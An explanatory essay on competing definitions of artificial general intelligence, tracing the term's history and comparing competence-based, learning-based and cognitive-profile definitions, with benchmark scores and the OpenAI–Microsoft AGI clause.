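# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: competence across tasks, or learning from experience and modelling the world

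## Where the term AGI came from and the ideas needed to compare its definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can handle many kinds of problem, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Nearly everyone who uses the term would accept that description, but they disagree about what "general" requires. Some use a competence definition, under which a machine qualifies by the range of tasks it performs and how well it performs them. Others use a learning definition, under which it qualifies by its ability to acquire skills or knowledge, whatever it can do at the start. A system that passed every professional examination on the day of its release but never learned anything afterwards would satisfy many competence definitions and fail most learning definitions.

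### The history of the term

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a nanotechnology conference. He argued that if factories and armies could run without people, rival states would feel pressure to arm quickly and strike first. His argument depended on machines that could replace human workers and officers, so he defined such a machine as an AI at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to gain general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. The machine did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. The definition includes acquiring knowledge but focuses on replacing people, and Gubrud noted that an owner could copy such a machine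 "without a 20-year educational process".

The people who later popularised the term had not seen his paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because specialised AI is real too. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, proposed "artificial general intelligence". But Peter Voss, another AI developer in the group, said on an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together. The existing term "strong AI" implied that current programs were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new name also recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence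 that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

Springer published the book at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. An AGI would solve complex problems in many domains and direct itself. Pennachin and Goertzel listed five abilities it should have. Three are solving problems in general, solving them in particular fields, and combining the two. The other two are learning from the environment, other systems and teachers, and learning from experience with new types of problem. They also wrote that only a system capable of learning, "especially autonomous and incremental learning", could achieve intelligence. Within ten years, the term had gained a requirement that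 Gubrud's definition barely touched. The idea behind that requirement is much older than the term and goes back at least to the "child machine" that Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

A research community formed around the name. Goertzel and his colleague Bruce Klein held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference series began in Memphis in 2008. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who had contributed a chapter to the book, took charge of the field's journal. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume describes AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including generalising to fundamentally new areas. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled that many researchers at the workshop had kept quiet about their interest in the subject because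 they feared for their reputations. He wanted the conferences to be open to every approach, and he deliberately separated the goal from any method of reaching it. That policy helped the field grow and let people with incompatible ideas of general intelligence work under one label.

In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said he had meant AGI as the name of a field of study. People online soon began to ask when "we" would have AGI, and the term came to mean a category of machines, "and then it needs a definition", as he put it. He acknowledged that he might have done better to define it at the start.

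OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same article reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he has no short definition. People have also come to use the term for something more demanding. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told the science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, and that others mean a machine with consciousness or a soul. Legg finds that this confusion distorts forecasts. When one person expects AGI in three years and another in twenty, he often discovers that they are using different definitions, and in some cases he agrees with what they expect to happen.

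### How developers build and run a present-day model

Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models or are built around one. Such a model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. It takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts numbers inside the network called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

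The first stage of training is pre-training. A computer runs the network over an enormous body of text and compares each prediction with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. The training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns a good deal of grammar and geography without anyone having to write in the rules or facts, because both help it predict the next token.

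In later training by reinforcement, the model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software, many times. An automatic checker, or a second model trained on people's judgements, scores each whole attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable.

After that, in most products, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. Each conversation has its own context, the text and other data that the model can take into account at one time. If a user invents a card game and types out the rules, a good model can play it at once, and may play better after a few corrections. This is in-context learning, in which the model improves at a task by using information in the context, with no change to its weights. When the conversation ends, the model loses the context, including the rules of the game.

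Software can partly make up for the loss by saving notes, such as the rules of the card game and which openings worked, in a file and adding that file to the next context. Legg describes a fuller remedy in which new information would first enter a store that the system could retrieve it from, and a training process would later work it into the underlying model. Saving notes does something like the first step, but only the second changes the model's weights. Researchers use the term continual learning for a system that keeps learning after release, retains what it has learned and does not lose its earlier skills. In December 2025, Legg still counted this among the things that AI systems did badly.

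The software that saves the notes is part of the harness, which is everything around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The harness can greatly affect a result. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, on unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals a player has to work out. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who asks what "the system" can do therefore has to say whether that includes the harness.

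ARC Prize's set of environments is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The written part of a driving test works in a similar way. Every candidate faces the same kind of questions under the same marking scheme, so the marks are comparable. A high mark shows that the candidate knows the road signs, but it shows much less about how they will handle a wet motorway at night. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that passing the bar examination does not show that a model can do a lawyer's work in messy conditions. A benchmark can also mislead when its questions, or similar ones, were in the training data.

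A world model is an internal model of an environment that a system can use to predict what will happen, including what an action would cause. People use one when they carry a sofa towards a doorway and realise, before they reach it, that it will get stuck unless they stand it on end. Some definitions of AGI require a machine to build such a model for itself.

### Breadth, performance and learning

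The question "Is it AGI?" combines three questions: how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, and how it acquires new abilities.

A system's breadth is separate from how well it performs. A pocket calculator outdoes any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, in Musser's comparison, were barely articulate but general. They would attempt a poem, a translation or a piece of advice, and do most of it poorly. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with language models, which follows if breadth is enough but not if a general intelligence must also perform well. Goertzel made the same distinction in a 2010 conference paper, which formally defined the generality of an intelligence separately from its degree. He also pointed out that no real system could be general without limit. Human generality is limited too. Pennachin and Goertzel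 note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

Learning varies independently of both. In the mid-1980s the computer scientist Doug Lenat began a project, Cyc, to give a machine common sense by writing it out in formal logic. Cyc came to cover many subjects, but trained staff typed in most of that knowledge; the machine did not learn it for itself. A two-year-old child can do few adult tasks, and none of them well, yet she picks up words, games and the use of a spoon without anyone redesigning her. Judged only on present performance, she would rank below much office software.

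The word "learning" also covers several abilities, such as learning from little practice, retaining what was learned, and learning without a lesson prepared by someone else. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of practice current models need. In Musser's article, he says a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet and would have read far less than a person has.

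Learning can matter under both families of definition. Legg's is a competence definition. He asks whether a machine can do the cognitive things that people typically can, which include picking up a new job over some months, so a machine that cannot do that falls short. Learning is then one of many abilities the machine needs. Under a learning definition, learning is the criterion, and the other abilities are evidence of what the machine has learned or of what its makers put in.

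### What a definition is for

Goertzel needed a goal that could bring scattered researchers together, and a loose description worked well for this. In 2006, a precise definition would probably have excluded approaches that nobody yet had grounds to reject.

A definition of AGI that allows only yes or no doesn't show how close a system is to meeting it, which makes scores attractive. Fortune (2026) describes a scheme from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which divides general intelligence into ten domains and gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, 57%. But as the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo says of benchmarks generally in the Science News article, nobody can tell where a model is struggling without a breakdown of its right and wrong answers, which a single score doesn't provide.

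A contract that depends on AGI needs a test that lets both parties recognise the day it arrives. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, held certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI was achieved. Tech Policy Press reports that a leaked agreement between the companies set the test as whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The figure had merit as a contract term because accountants can check a profit, but it is a poor definition of intelligence. When Legg was asked about a similar test, whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million, he replied that a trading algorithm might manage it and be able to do nothing else. A narrow product with enough customers could likewise earn $100 billion.

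In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced terms under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to the text that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog. In February 2026 the companies still described the definition as unchanged, but they dropped the arrangement later that year, as Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. By September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could call AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" as he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

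Public policy has different needs from a contract. A rule meant to prevent harm should take effect before the harm occurs, and a system can be dangerous while it is still narrow. For example, a program that only found flaws in banking software could be dangerous but would fail any test of breadth. Regulators also have reason to care about learning, because tests before release can examine only the abilities a system has at that point, and a system that goes on learning may acquire others afterwards. They may therefore have good reason to prefer a definition that includes learning, even though it would be irrelevant to a customer who wants a contract summarised by noon.

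## AGI as competence across many tasks

Under a competence definition, a machine counts as AGI if it performs well across many tasks, regardless of how its makers built it or whether it has thoughts or feelings. This view is older than the term AGI. Its proponents have argued more about which tasks to use than about the principle, and have proposed conversation, paid jobs and samples of all the mental work people do.

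### From conversation to employment

In the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague, and he wanted a question that people could settle with a test. Conversation suits such a test because the judge can bring up any subject. In Turing's examples, the judge asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

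Judges are easy to fool, however. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig recall that an older chatbot called Mitsuku sometimes fooled them by abruptly changing the subject and repeating a coherent passage of text. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took real people for human, according to Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. Such a result shows that the machine sounds the way judges expect a person to sound, which is poor evidence that it could do a person's job. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) listed the usual complaints about the Turing test, including that it depends too much on language and has no connection to the physical world. He found it paradoxical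 that these complaints led to demands for broader and harder tests.

In 1976 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set a wider target, "general intelligent action". They meant behaviour with the same scope as human action, suited to the system's own ends and to the demands of its surroundings. They hypothesised that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means" for such action (quoted in Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). Agüera y Arcas and Norvig report that programs built on explicit symbols and logic were always brittle, partly because words such as "chair" and "red" have no exact definitions. Neural networks have since overtaken those programs, but the target has not needed revision because it specifies only behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

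Nils Nilsson, another early leader in the field, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's test with an employment test, which a program passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. A system without a body cannot get full marks because it cannot do the cleaning job. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the employment test even more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", which a robot would pass by enrolling at a university, taking classes as people do and earning a degree.

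Nilsson's rule gives partial credit, which makes it more useful than a pass mark for tracking progress. But the score depends on how occupations are weighted. Suppose a machine can do four of the ten occupations on a list, and those four employ a tenth of the workers. It scores 40% if all occupations count equally, but 10% if they are weighted by number of workers.

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 also defines AGI by work, but more strictly. It requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas Nilsson required only that machines do a job acceptably. The systems must also be highly autonomous, which excludes even a brilliant assistant that needs someone to set up every step. The definition gives no method for adding up the value of the work and leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

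### The argument from behaviour

The argument for judging machines by what they do starts from how people judge one another. Without examining a colleague's brain, we credit her with intelligence because she handles problems well, including some she has not seen before. It would be odd to refuse a machine the same treatment just because it is a machine.

The next premise is that a definition requiring consciousness or real understanding is unworkable, because researchers have not agreed on a way to detect them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that asking the system does not help, since its answer depends on how the developer has tuned it. Even the people who study these models cannot fully explain them. "We do not understand why we were successful," Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at San Diego, told Johnson.

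Finally, the effects people care about depend on what systems do. A program that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings does the same harm whether or not it understands what a pension is. An employer choosing between hiring someone and using a machine wants to know if the machine can do the work. If people want a definition of AGI because of effects like these, it should refer to capabilities.

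Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that critics who think passing a test is not enough to show general intelligence should improve the test. They reject some critics' demand that a system also be built the right way, for example with explicit symbols. Other critics say that a neural network cannot reach general intelligence, which is a prediction that a good test could refute.

The weakest step is the comparison with people. When a person passes a medical exam, we assume that she can also do many related things that the exam left out. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains that this assumption is reasonable for a person but risky for a machine, because the designers of human tests assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept this point about exams and add that developers often tune a model to the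 types of question on the test. Behaviour can still be the criterion, but a machine has to show much more of it than a person does to justify the same conclusion. Some critics go further and object that a system's apparent competence might just be memorisation.

Learning also counts as behaviour, since a tester can observe it by teaching the system an unfamiliar game. The most detailed competence definition includes learning for this reason.

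### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. All eight team members, including Shane Legg, worked at Google DeepMind.

"Levels of AGI" first proposes defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. This removes consciousness and human-like understanding from the definition, along with Gubrud's comparison with the complexity of the brain. A related principle is to judge a system by its potential, whether or not it is deployed. A system that can do the required tasks is an AGI even if the law or public opposition keeps it out of use. A definition based on how many workers machines had already replaced would partly measure those obstacles.

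Under the other principles, a general system needs performance as well as breadth. It must handle cognitive tasks. Physical tasks add to its generality but aren't required, so it would not have to do the work of Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner. Testers should prefer tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to score. The definition should also set out stages of progress, as the car industry's levels of driving automation do, instead of a single endpoint.

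A system's potential is harder to define than it sounds. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory but say it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Anyone assessing potential therefore has to decide how much help a system may have. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently with two harnesses because they gave it different amounts of help.

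The levels form a grid of performance against generality. Morris and colleagues filled it in as follows in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
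| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; would be superintelligence |

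A system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that level in the general column. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so its overall rating was "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier definitions, including Legg's, and place the Charter's standard two levels higher, at Exceptional.

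The percentiles are more demanding than they look because, above the Emerging level, testers would compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. They would compare its English prose, for example, only with that of people fluent in English. A typical solicitor is much worse at programming than the median programmer, and much worse at translating Korean than the median translator. Probably no person would count as Competent across most of the grid's tasks, so the standard is closer to the abilities of a well-staffed organisation than to those of an individual.

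Morris and colleagues also require a general system to have metacognitive abilities, especially the ability to learn new skills. They reason that developers cannot prepare a system for every use, so a system that could not learn would eventually meet ordinary tasks it could not do. They add that it should know when to ask for help. This brings their definition close to a learning definition, although learning remains one requirement among many. They leave open whether a system must always pass the metacognitive tasks to earn a level. They also do not specify how long a new skill has to last, so it is unclear whether a model that learned a card game within one conversation and then lost the skill would meet the requirement.

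The grid has only two columns, so Siri and AlphaGo both count as narrow, although Siri can do many more things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality on a six-level scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A system at G.0 can do nothing in any domain. G.1 is for an agent that has mastered one task, such as a single game, but cannot transfer the ability even to closely related tasks. G.2 covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games, and G.3 covers several domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic. G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers every human cognitive task. They rate AlphaGo G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 G.3.

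Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately, and on that scale the order is reversed. AlphaGo ranks a level above ChatGPT-3.5 because it chose its moves without human oversight, while ChatGPT-3.5 needed a person to start each task and check the result. The Charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, so a system could be fully general on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales and still not meet the Charter's definition because it waited for instructions.

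### The case that AGI already exists

Some people who hold the competence view think machines have already met the standard. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were general in five respects: the topics they covered, the tasks they could attempt, the languages they used, the kinds of data they handled (images and sound as well as text), and their ability to follow instructions for something new. They gave most weight to the last, because earlier systems could do only the tasks their engineers had planned, whereas a model that learns in context can attempt anything someone can describe. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask the model for examples.

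Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Morris and colleagues reply that breadth has to come with performance, and that a model whose code is not reliably correct is not yet good enough. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, places the announcement in a long tradition of overoptimism, citing Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer. That history is a reason to check such claims carefully, but it isn't evidence of what a particular model can do. The reply about performance is stronger, because ENIAC calculated correctly, whereas the code these models write is not reliably correct.

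Agüera y Arcas restated his case in September 2026. He told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that this is not true of people, who can lose their speech through brain damage and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. In the same article, Goertzel says that Astra does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A defender of the competence view might count the first half of that remark in Astra's favour, but Goertzel did not say that Astra could do everything he can.

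Early in 2026, Bergen and three San Diego colleagues, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and David Danks, argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson, they require strong performance within each domain as well as breadth, so the reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig does not refute their argument. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the leading models already met the first two, and that requiring the third would set a standard that almost every human fails.

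They answer several objections by applying them to people. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases and we still call them intelligent. This shows that error alone does not disqualify a machine, but not that the errors are equally common or equally easy to catch, which an employer would want to know. The four answer the objection that models have no body by noting that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His example counts against the view that intelligence needs working limbs, but it is weaker against the view that a mind has to acquire its knowledge through a body, since Hawking had the use of his for about twenty years before his illness.

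Chen and his colleagues find AGI where Morris and colleagues, using their 2023 grid, found only its beginnings, partly because the models are newer and partly because the standards differ. Chen and his colleagues ask whether a model has the flexible competence of an individual human, and no individual is good at everything. Morris and colleagues compare a model with skilled people in one field after another, so a system could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

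*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog essay, objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The objection has some merit, because showing that a machine has the general intelligence of an ordinary person does not show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is how the Charter defines AGI.

### Who chooses the tasks

Every competence definition needs a list of tasks, and whoever draws it up has a good deal of influence over whether a system counts as AGI. The AGI Society records that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. If mathematics makes up 80% of a combined score and AutomationBench 20%, Astra gets 86%, but the same model gets 53% if the weights are reversed.

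Particular lists show the difficulty of defining AGI by a set of tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues comment that failing some of these may show that a system is not an AGI, but that passing them all might not show that it is. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage later drew up ten substantially different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Someone else could reasonably have chosen ten other tasks or a different threshold.

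Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, but they did not publish a list of tasks. Nor do they set the exact share a system must pass, saying only that it will probably be very high and below 100%. They also note that a claim of AGI is easier to refute than to confirm, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. If critics keep looking and find only odd and specialised failures, the choice of list no longer matters much. Google's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), instead derives its categories from the study of human cognition.

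The objection therefore matters most for systems that do very well on some reasonable lists of tasks and poorly on others. Whether someone calls such a system AGI depends mostly on which list they prefer. A living benchmark, which gains new tasks over time, does not remove this difficulty, because people still have to agree on what to add.

### Economic value as a measure

The best argument for the Charter's definition is that using paid work as the list of tasks avoids arguments over what to include. Paid work covers a huge variety of tasks that somebody wants done, and wages offer a rough way to weight them that no AI researcher invented.

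But prices depend on more than difficulty. Morris and colleagues note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, although book sales or a chief executive's success may indirectly reflect some of it. Prices also change as machines improve. When a machine makes a task cheap, that task becomes a smaller part of the economy's value, so a system could improve steadily while "most economically valuable work" still consisted of whatever it could not do. Davis observes that new technology may also transform a whole process instead of doing what people did before, so a machine's score on human abilities may be irrelevant to how useful it is.

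Profit is a worse measure of general intelligence than the work a system can do. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that "equating 'capable' with 'capitalist' seems dubious". Chen and his colleagues likewise treat profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not as part of its definition.

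The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft shows that an economic threshold for AGI can be unrelated to capability. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the contract combined the Charter's standard with the $100 billion threshold. According to reporting quoted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, that sum was the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to receive. The threshold therefore came from a cap on investors' returns rather than an estimate of what an intelligent machine could do. The contract did follow the principle of potential over deployment, since the systems needed only the ability to generate the money.

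Before the companies dropped the AGI clause, Microsoft was due to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the expert panel verified AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, those payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), new principles that OpenAI published that month give AGI less weight than the Charter did.

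OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on paid work by judging the quality of what they produce rather than how much money they make. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. This resembles Turing's test, but asking which work is better is more useful than asking which came from the machine. At the release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

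Each GDPval task comes with its instructions and files, so the test leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants. Newer models do less well on tests of longer work at a computer. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. None of these percentages is the fraction Nilsson wanted, because they measure performance on individual tasks, and an employee who completed only 70% of her tasks would soon lose her job.

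## AGI as a full profile of human cognitive abilities

Some researchers have tried to define AGI by a list of mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and hearing, because anyone can challenge a list of tasks by proposing a different one. There are far fewer abilities than tasks, and psychologists have been classifying abilities for more than a century. This is still a competence definition, since it is based on how well a system performs, but it always counts learning as one of the abilities. A system that cannot retain what it learns has a gap in its profile, however good it is at everything else.

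### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The most widely used list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some tests correlate more closely than others, however. A person's vocabulary, for example, is a better guide to their general knowledge than to how well they can rotate a shape in their head. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a smaller number of underlying variables that would account for the correlations among many tests. Where several tests correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest, the analysis gives them their own factor, which psychologists interpret as a broad ability. Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies arranged the factors in three layers, with general intelligence,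 or *g*, at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. *M3GIA* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in the current theory, and considers nine of the broad ones well supported.

Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. If every adult had some ability to the same degree, it would not make their scores vary, so the analysis would miss it. A list of abilities derived this way could therefore omit something that all people have and a machine lacks.

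### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned CHC theory into a scoring scheme. The team included Kevin McGrew, a major contributor to the theory, and Gary Marcus, who had rejected the 2023 claim that AGI had arrived. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Their standard is one educated person, whereas Morris and colleagues' grid compares a system with skilled people in many fields. Their definition also leaves out economic value.

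According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, from McGrew's list of 16. They arranged the others into ten domains and gave each domain a tenth of the total score.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Earn top marks in advanced school exams in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
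| Reading and writing | Proofread a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
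| Visual processing | Work out which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scheme specifies which abilities to test, often with score thresholds, and lets testers use the best tests available. For inductive reasoning, the team used private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the candidate works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. A system earns nothing for scoring below the human median, one point for scoring above it, and two for reaching the 90th percentile. Testers present the puzzles once in pictures and once in words, and GPT-5 earned two of the four available points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices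 in words than in pictures, which suggests that they lost marks mainly because of poor visual perception. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording test questions to guard against models that have trained on them.

Full marks require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" implies. They require a 90th-percentile score on Raven's matrices, which nine people in ten don't reach by definition, and knowledge of multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone who has mastered every domain tested. A typical graduate would lose points too, so a model that scores 57% is not necessarily less capable than a particular graduate.

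GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model earned any points for long-term memory storage. The tests for that domain resemble what a new employee has to do in the first two weeks. For example, a tester teaches the system a procedure for cleaning up a certain kind of data, then asks it to clean up a new file after a week's worth of experiences. Other items ask it to match names to faces it saw two days earlier, or to keep following a user's preferences for signing emails without a reminder.

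These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only those two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model* relied on the same scores in November 2026. A newer model would probably gain most in vision, hearing and accuracy. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would not raise the mathematics score.

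### Capability contortions

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but many users would not have noticed. A programmer can put an entire codebase into the context, and the model will answer questions as though it had worked on the project for months. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability, here working memory, compensates for a missing one, long-term storage. An employee who remembered nothing from previous days could manage in a similar way by starting each morning with a transcript of everything anyone had said to her since she joined. She would seem well informed in her first week, but after a year the reading would take her whole working day. Long contexts similarly take a lot of computation to process, can overload the model's attention, and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

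Web search can be a contortion too. A model that would otherwise invent a date can look it up and answer correctly, which hides its unreliable recall. Search also obscures the model's lack of a lasting record of its interactions with the user.

To keep contortions out of the memory score, testers must switch off external tools such as search and ask their questions in a new session, separate from the one in which the system first saw the material. This prevents the system from relying on a long context, but it is debatable whether notes that a product saves for itself count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind a more thorough remedy, such as an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights based on experience.

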